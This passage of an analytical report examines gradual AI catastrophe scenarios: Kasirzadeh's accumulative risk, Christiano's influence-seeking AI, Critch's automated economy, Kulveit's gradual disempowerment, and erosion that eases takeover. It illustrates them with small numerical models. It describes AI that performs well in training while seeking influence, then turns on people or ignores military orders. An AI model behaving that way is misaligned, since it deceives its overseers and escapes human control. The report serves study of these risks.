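A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people without power. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications start to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

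The six harms contribute unequally to this ending. Insecurity makes the attack possible, economic fragility spreads the damage, and manipulation and distrust slow the repairs. Surveillance and rights infringement matter mainly because they reduce trust. Surveillance could also make this ending less likely by helping police find the attackers before they strike. Interacting harms do not always make each other worse, so the scenario would need an argument for each connection.

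*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies Kasirzadeh's idea to employment. It argues that less widely shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could polarise societies and eventually lead to catastrophe.

### A small model of damage and repair

The difference between a society that copes and one that collapses can be quite small. The following model is this report's own, not Kasirzadeh's, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose each shock, such as a cyberattack or a market crash, adds 5 points of damage. Society repairs a fifth of the existing damage every year, and collapses if damage reaches 60. With n shocks a year,

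damage next year = 0.8 × damage this year + 5n

Damage levels off when a year's repairs equal a year's new damage, which happens at 25n.

| Year | Damage with two shocks a year | Damage with three shocks a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 18 | 27 |
| 4 | 30 | 44 |
| 6 | 37 | 55 |
| 8 | 42 | 62 (collapse) |
| Long-run level | 50 | 75 |

Society collapses only if there are more than 2.4 shocks a year. With two a year, it ends up badly damaged but never collapses. With three, damage rises toward 75 and crosses the collapse threshold after about eight years, even though no single shock does more than a twelfth of the damage needed.

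This version leaves out the loss of resilience, because society keeps repairing the same share of the damage each year. In MISTER, distrust and disinformation also slow repairs. Suppose damage has levelled off at 50 with two shocks a year, and society can then repair only a tenth of it each year. Damage will cross 60 in the third year, although the shocks are no larger or more frequent.

The trigger in MISTER is so large that it might cause a collapse even without the earlier harms. In the model, a society with 50 points of damage needs 10 more to collapse, the equivalent of two ordinary shocks, while an undamaged society would need 60, or twelve shocks at once. The accumulated damage therefore determines whether society collapses if the trigger adds more than 10 points but less than 60.

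An attack that cuts off power on three continents might score 60 points by itself. If so, the catastrophe would have happened without the years of manipulation and surveillance, and MISTER would be an example of decisive risk. Such an attack would also require an attacker with exceptional abilities, which again raises the question of whether anyone's AI could be that far ahead. A better example for the accumulative hypothesis would be a trigger that healthy societies have survived before, such as a blackout on the scale of the one in 2003.

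### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kasirzadeh for leaving out the fact that people usually notice when things are going wrong, and some try to do something about it. Jedlička says that feedback in her scenario only ever increases the risk, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

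This omission is serious because a modest correction can change the result. Suppose that in the model with three shocks a year, people become alarmed once damage passes 40 and start repairing 30 per cent of it each year instead of 20. Damage then levels off at 50, and the collapse does not happen (own arithmetic). OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small real-world example of such a correction.

Jedlička points out that disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. He notes that the workers AI threatens are now often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

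His criticism is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh notes in a footnote that negative feedback can contain an escalating process up to a point, and MISTER includes protests, riots and wars. But these come after the trigger, and the scenario has no organised opposition in the years before it, when opposition could still change how companies and governments use AI.

Resistance would not necessarily make the world safer, either. Jedlička himself expects that people who depend on the AI industry may come into conflict, possibly violent, with people it has harmed. A government that suppressed a revolt might entrench the existing order for decades. In the model, a strike that wins better safeguards speeds up repair, but a civil war is another shock. His argument therefore makes a smooth decline into collapse less believable, but it does not clearly make collapse less likely.

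He also introduces the term "social singularity" for a break in society that comes from expecting very powerful AI, possibly before anyone has built it. If enough people believed that a technological singularity was close, their reaction might redirect or stop AI development, which would help prevent the singularity they expected.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries is stronger evidence against a worldwide collapse. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has more social protection for people who lose their jobs, while China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI. These regions are unlikely to become equally fragile at the same time. If three regions were each fragile a third of the time, independently of one another, all three would be fragile at once less than 4 per cent of the time (own arithmetic). The true figure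 would be higher because the regions share markets, software and suppliers.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one region or industry can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

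Her reply explains how a collapse could become very large, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 did not cause an unrecoverable collapse, and the same global connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines. After the 2003 blackout, most people had power again within days, partly because neighbouring grids were still working.

The strongest argument from interconnection is that a global collapse would leave no neighbours to help. When earlier civilisations fell, people elsewhere carried on farming, trading and teaching. But this argument works only if the collapse reaches nearly everywhere, which fits poorly with Kasirzadeh's description of the accumulative path. She says only some parts of society are closely connected to critical AI systems, so people might start to rebuild in the others.

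*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the missing step clearly. An argument for existential risk has to explain how humanity's options for survival and restoration become permanently unavailable. For existential risk that comes through a catastrophe, it gives the formula

p(existential) = p(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance of avoiding a permanent loss once the catastrophe has happened. Suppose the chance of a global collapse is 20 per cent. If Q is 50 per cent, the existential risk is 10 per cent, but if Q is 99 per cent, the risk is only 0.2 per cent (own arithmetic). Two people could agree completely about MISTER's blackouts, riots and market crashes and still disagree fiftyfold about the existential risk.

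Kasirzadeh says little about Q in MISTER. She writes that recovery would be extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she does not identify what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries. War might, although Thorstad reports the view that even using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not be enough. The engineered pathogens in the scenario may be a greater danger, but they play little part in its ending.

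The small model has the same gap, since a damage level of 60 marks only the point at which society stops functioning. If the shocks ended after the collapse and people kept repairing a fifth of the damage each year, damage would fall below 30 within four years. The collapse is permanent only if repair stops for good, and that assumption needs its own justification.

Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is much easier to defend because it does not depend on Q. A breakdown that killed ten million people would meet Sotala's definition of a catastrophe. But the weaker version gives up the claim most likely to persuade people who care mainly about extinction, since they can accept that social harms may cause a catastrophe and still think humanity would recover.

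The permanence problem also separates her hypothesis from some that researchers group with it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies accumulative risk as gradual loss of control, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work. But her scenario ends in a collapse from which people might recover. If people slowly lost control to AI systems, society might keep functioning, with no collapse to recover from.

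### Is the hypothesis too complex to use?

Another objection is that nobody can track the interactions among many small harms over decades. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is an advantage, because it leads researchers to study connections that are missing from a simple story about a paper-clip machine. She hopes that researchers will eventually use computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

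Kasirzadeh is right that a simple model can be misleading, but a complex one is useful only if it helps people tell a dangerous situation from a safe one. Her hypothesis cannot yet do that, because she does not say how much damage is too much or which connections matter most. She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to identify critical thresholds and to calculate how smaller risks combine. Until they have these, almost any period of trouble could look like the early part of an accumulative catastrophe.

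It might be useful to measure how long societies take to recover from small shocks. Kasirzadeh cites research on early-warning signals of sudden change in a system, and slower recovery is one of the best known. In the model, a society that repairs a fifth of the damage each year takes about three years to undo half the damage from a shock, while one that repairs only a tenth takes six and a half (own arithmetic). If hospitals, power companies or banks took longer and longer to recover from similar cyberattacks, that would be evidence of falling resilience. Faster recovery would count against the hypothesis.

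Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one. That is not evidence that they are equally likely, since both could be improbable for different reasons. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a similar idea more modestly in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, arguing only that a catastrophe from interacting harms is plausible enough to deserve attention. Kasirzadeh's argument also supports only about that much.

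### When AI stops improving

The distinction matters for people who expect AI progress to slow down. Vredenburgh's paper is a commentary on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe four ways humanity might survive AI, any one of which is enough in their model. AI might hit a technical limit before it becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people might ban its further development. If powerful AI arrives, it might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might be able to reliably keep it safe.

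Vredenburgh objects that a technical limit would protect people only from decisive risk. Banks, armies and governments could keep connecting today's AI systems to one another for decades after the systems stopped improving. Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth in machine intelligence therefore don't count against the accumulative hypothesis, which doesn't depend on such growth. Slower progress might still reduce accumulative risk, because institutions would have more time to adapt to each new system.

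A ban is also harder to achieve when harms accumulate. An accident might frighten governments into prohibiting dangerous AI, much as accidents turned many people against nuclear power. But a system slowly losing resilience may absorb every shock until it nears the threshold for collapse, as the banks did. An accident bad enough to change people's minds might then also trigger the collapse.

Vredenburgh worries about any policy of waiting for an accident. If a regulator kept safety rules loose so that an accident would build support for a ban, she thinks the regulator would be using the victims merely as a means to help others. A regulator who kept the rules loose only to promote economic growth might avoid that objection, but would have no plan for making the accident large enough to cause a ban and small enough to survive.

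Many people would turn instead to the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that the result depends on how many decisions they consider together. Suppose a thousand separate uses of AI each add a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe. Any one of them may look well worth the risk, especially if it improves medical care, but together they bring the chance of catastrophe to about 10 per cent (own arithmetic). The principle might therefore allow each use but forbid the whole set, and it includes no rule for deciding which of the two a government should evaluate. Vredenburgh expects politicians to evaluate each use separately, given how they have dealt with climate change.

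### Who should watch for which risk?

Kasirzadeh proposes different kinds of oversight for the two risks. For decisive risk, she favours strict central control, including international agreements like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a central authority that could respond quickly in an emergency. For accumulative risk, she suggests a network of local and regional bodies that monitor the effects of AI in their own areas, as environmental agencies monitor pollution.

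Local bodies are more likely to notice that a hospital's software keeps failing or that a town no longer trusts its news, but they could easily miss the combined damage. Suppose three agencies each record one shock a year. In the model, one shock a year levels off at a harmless 25, so each agency could honestly report that its own area was safe. But if all three shocks damage the same connected society, it is heading for collapse, and somebody has to combine the reports to see that.

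Kasirzadeh partly deals with this by asking for an overall view of how separate projects affect existential risk. She also proposes a regularly updated "risk contribution checklist" for AI developers. Vredenburgh's suggestion is more concrete. She thinks researchers should look for ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI, similar to the stress tests central banks use to calculate whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A test might assess whether hospitals could keep treating patients if their main AI supplier and the power grid failed in the same week.

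The two kinds of oversight can also conflict. A central authority strong enough to control every advanced AI project might need extensive powers of surveillance, one of the harms in MISTER. The authority would also be an obvious target for anyone trying to take over a state from within.

Kasirzadeh's proposal to limit connections avoids some of this conflict. She recommends against connecting the whole world to a superintelligence, because a machine that cannot reach most infrastructure has much less power to destroy humanity. The same precaution could also reduce accumulative risk by keeping failures from spreading and preserving working systems that people could use to rebuild. However, power grids, banks and hospitals would have to keep separate systems and spare capacity that they seldom use.

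## Other gradual routes, and whether harms are building up

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with society breaking down. In other gradual accounts, the economy keeps growing and governments keep working, but people lose the ability to steer them. No company or AI system has to win a race for this to happen.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano thinks a sudden takeover by one powerful AI is probably not how things would go wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two other problems.

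One gradual route begins with the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep those that work, but trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. Police could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, either by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints. At first, people notice when meeting a target doesn't achieve what they wanted, and they correct the target. As systems become more complex, people need AI to make the corrections too, and they train that AI on easily measured targets as well. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Human influence fades, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

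The other problem is AI that seeks influence. Such an AI has good reason to perform well in training, so developers can't easily distinguish it from one that simply does its job. It would behave well as long as that served its interests. But a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might leave people unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once, and the AI systems would then have more to gain by turning against people.

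This resembles the trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but Christiano explains why people could not simply rebuild. The survivors would be left with powerful AI systems that they probably could not get rid of. This explanation holds only if training often produces influence-seeking AI, and Christiano says he doesn't know how often it would.

In the comments under his essay, Christiano says he expects people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they fail, he thinks a robot takeover might follow within about a year, mainly because technology would be advancing so fast. His account therefore depends more on rapid growth than its slow beginning suggests, so Thorstad's doubts about such growth still matter. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thinks a half-controlled world would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the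 manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control.

### An economy that no longer needs people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch sees competition as the main cause. In his essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is responsible.

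In one gradual route, companies use AI to advise their managers and then to replace them. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction and robots, until they need nothing from the rest of the economy. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that they are doing any harm. By the time everyone recognises the danger, people depend on these companies too heavily to stop them. Production then uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

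Critch retells the story with AI replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition always favours whoever automates faster. Making one company's AI safe would therefore not be enough, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

Readers asked why an AI loyal to a company's owners would let them run out of food when it could warn the board or buy farmland. Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees, and that boards would tell their AI to stop consulting them because consultation was slow, even while wishing that all the other boards would slow down too. Small losses can add up. If each of 100 rounds of delegation preserved 99 per cent of what the owners cared about, and nobody corrected the losses, only 37 per cent would remain (own arithmetic).

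Readers also thought that looking after people would cost the companies very little. Critch agreed about the long run, but expected companies that ignored human values to gain a large advantage early on. The size of the advantage depends on whether looking after people means giving them money or consulting them on decisions. Suppose a company that reinvests all its profits grows by 10 per cent a year. A rival that gives 1 per cent of its profits to people grows by 9.9 per cent, and after 50 years it is only about 4 per cent smaller. If consulting people instead cuts the rival's growth to 5 per cent, it ends up a tenth of the size (own arithmetic). A company could therefore easily stay competitive while paying a small tax to support people, but not if a human veto slowed every decision.

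### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people because they need them. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of its output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if every AI did what it was told.

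Competition makes this hard to resist, because companies and countries that insist on human oversight may lose to those that don't. Some remedies also create new dependence. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on that income, and the government would no longer rely on them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that people might stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford basic necessities. They argue that the loss would be global and permanent and could lead to extinction.

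As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Norway became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, so it is not a full test of the idea.

Jedlička objects that the paper gives little attention to revolt and assumes that AI-assisted security forces would contain it. He also expects people to form emotional bonds with AI companions and carers, which would make some people more accepting of AI and lead others to defend their independence. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because any country that gives up the benefits of AI loses power to others. As with Critch's argument about companies, this one is strong only if keeping people involved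 is a large competitive disadvantage.

### How the accounts differ

| Scenario | What people lose first | Role of competition | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulated harms | Resilience to shocks | One of several pressures | A trigger causes collapse |
| Christiano's measurable goals | The ability to correct AI's targets | Punishes countries that slow down | Lasting loss of influence |
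| Christiano's influence-seeking AI | Reliable control over automated systems | Favours AI that gains influence | Sudden breakdown, with AI still in power |
| Critch's automated companies | Their role in running companies | Main cause | Extinction while production continues |
| Kulveit's disempowerment | Their usefulness to institutions | Pushes companies and states to automate | Lasting loss of influence, possibly extinction |

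The differences affect which warning signs to look for. Before the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes, hospitals and power companies should take longer to recover from failures, but a society losing control to AI might recover faster than ever. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring human influence directly, for example through AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

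### What would show that harms accumulate?

A long list of harms is not enough. If people deal with ten unrelated scams within a week, society may be no weaker afterwards. Evidence of accumulation would include:

- Harmful events becoming more frequent or more severe, after allowing for better reporting.
- Institutions taking longer to recover from events of similar size.
- Harm in one part of society making harm in another part worse.

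Causal links between different parts of society are especially hard to establish, because two problems can worsen at the same time without either causing the other. For example, a recession might put young people out of work and also reduce their trust in government.

### Persuasion that mostly wears off

AI can already change political opinions more effectively than skilled people can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

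The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, both compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

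The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

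Most of the effect was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Whether persuasion accumulates therefore depends on how often it happens. Suppose every conversation works as well as the first, and its effect fades by the same proportion each month, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months. With one conversation a year, about 1.4 points would remain just before the next one. With one a month, about 61 points would eventually remain (own arithmetic). That is surely too high, since people get used to an argument and opposing campaigns would also use AI. But it suggests that an AI people talk to every day could matter far more than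 a single very persuasive conversation.

The experiments also measured an ability rather than harm from its use. Charities and propagandists can both use this ability, and accurate arguments can leave people better informed.

### Young workers

Employment is a clearer example of a steady trend. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no evidence of widespread job losses. But for people aged 22 to 25, employment in jobs highly exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed jobs. This gap has widened steadily since it was first reported in August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

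The 19 per cent gap is measured relative to young people's employment in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of the exposed jobs have disappeared. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10 per cent, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by 11 per cent. With growth of 25 per cent, it would have risen slightly (own arithmetic).

AI may not be the cause, either. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Remote work could also be responsible, because people can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, where it is harder to train beginners. In an earlier edition of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a relative decline of 16 per cent after controlling for shocks to individual firms, and said the result held when they excluded technology firms or jobs that people could do remotely. This makes remote work a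 less likely explanation, but it can't rule out every other difference between the jobs. Brookings describes such studies as showing how employment trends correlate with exposure to AI.

The timing also raises doubt about whether AI is the cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November that year, so a decline that started much earlier probably had another cause.

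If AI is responsible, the trend fits Kulveit's account better than Kasirzadeh's. Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers will stop investing in people's skills when they expect AI to take over the work. The damage might become obvious only years later, when companies run short of experienced staff. The revised version of Kasirzadeh's scenario assumes that automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs by 2040, and nothing in the payroll data yet resembles that.

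### Counting incidents

Counts of AI incidents are difficult to interpret, even though they seem the most direct way to find out whether harms are becoming more frequent. The total can rise because AI is failing more often, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying closer attention. If reported incidents double while the use of AI triples, the number of incidents per use falls by a third. AI has then become safer to use, but society has twice as many incidents to deal with, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on the total number of incidents.

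A simple count also gives the attack on Hugging Face the same weight as a chatbot that invents a refund policy. A database that could be used to test for accumulation would need to record how much damage each incident did, how long recovery took, and whether an earlier incident had made the damage worse.

### Where harms might reinforce each other

The persuasion experiments provide a little evidence about links between different parts of society. The donation experiment measured how talking with an AI affects what people do with their money, though with at most a pound at stake. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Worse education might therefore make people more vulnerable to AI persuasion, although the experiment did not test this by varying education.

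The larger links are mostly assumptions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could give more influence to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them, but their experiments did not test this. The payroll study did not examine whether young people who missed out on jobs lost trust in government. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use profits from AI to weaken regulation, and cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes. The tobacco campaign is good evidence that companies can use their profits this way, but not that AI has made the problem worse.

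*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* presents the path from AI adoption through job loss to poverty as a flowchart. This makes the assumptions easier to see but doesn't test them.

Researchers could test some of these links. They could repeat the persuasion experiment with people who had recently lost their jobs and similar people who had not, to see whether losing a job makes people easier for the AI to persuade. They could also compare towns where hiring of young workers fell at different times, to see whether trust in local institutions fell soon afterwards.

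### Would the loss be permanent?

None of these gradual accounts requires a singleton, so they don't have to meet Thorstad's demand for an explanation of how one AI would come to rule the world. They still require very capable AI. Critch's scenario depends on factories that can run without people, and the one from Kulveit and colleagues depends on machines that outcompete people in almost every role. Each account also needs an argument that people could never regain control.

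Extinction is permanent, but it is the least supported step in Critch's story. Companies would have to destroy the air and water that people need, even though people would still have governments and armies when the shortages began. Critch answers that stopping the companies would by then require a civil war against them and everyone who depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues explain better than Kasirzadeh why the harm could be permanent. Workers and soldiers have often won rights because those in power needed them. People who were no longer needed could not bargain by striking or refusing to fight, and AI-assisted police could prevent a revolt.

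Even so, control that is hard to regain could still be regained eventually. If people had a 5 per cent chance of regaining it in each decade, their chance would be 40 per cent within a century and 99 per cent within a thousand years. If the chance instead started at 5 per cent and halved every decade, the chance of ever regaining control would be only about 10 per cent (own arithmetic). The argument for permanence therefore depends on the chance of recovery continuing to shrink, perhaps because AI keeps getting better at suppressing resistance.

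People may also disagree about whether a comfortable but powerless life would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own goals. Someone who cares mainly about people's happiness might think it much less serious.

### When erosion makes a takeover easier

A slow loss of control could also make a sudden seizure of power easier. In Bostrom's argument, an AI becomes much stronger than everyone who might resist it, but a similar gap could open if those people became weaker.

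Wei Dai, commenting in the same discussion, describes how this might happen through economic competition. AI-run companies might merge and work as a unit more easily than human-run ones. Some countries would forbid such mergers, but others would permit them in order to gain an advantage, until one AI ran a whole economy. That AI could then gain a decisive strategic advantage and turn against people, even though no single AI was far ahead when the process began. Christiano accepts that this could make the dangers he describes worse.

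In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely scenarios involve a world where very few people understand the most important fields. Officials in such a world would struggle to judge an AI's advice or notice that something was wrong. His essay gives the example of military leaders who issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They may have lost control long before, but had no reason to find out.

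Erosion could make a takeover attempt much more likely to succeed, even if the attacker becomes no more capable. Suppose officials, soldiers and rival AI systems each have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping an attempt. The attempt then has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If erosion reduces each of their chances to 50 per cent, the attempt's chance of success rises to 12.5 per cent (own arithmetic).

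The result might still not be a singleton. Shulman imagines a case in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan's AI remains under human control, and both kinds of state survive.

Quick recovery from small failures could even hide the danger. Christiano points out that if people are good at fixing small problems, they may never see a medium-sized failure that warns them of a large one. A hospital that restores its AI within an hour of every fault looks resilient even if its staff have forgotten how to work without it. The hospital would have to switch the AI off for a day to find out whether they have.
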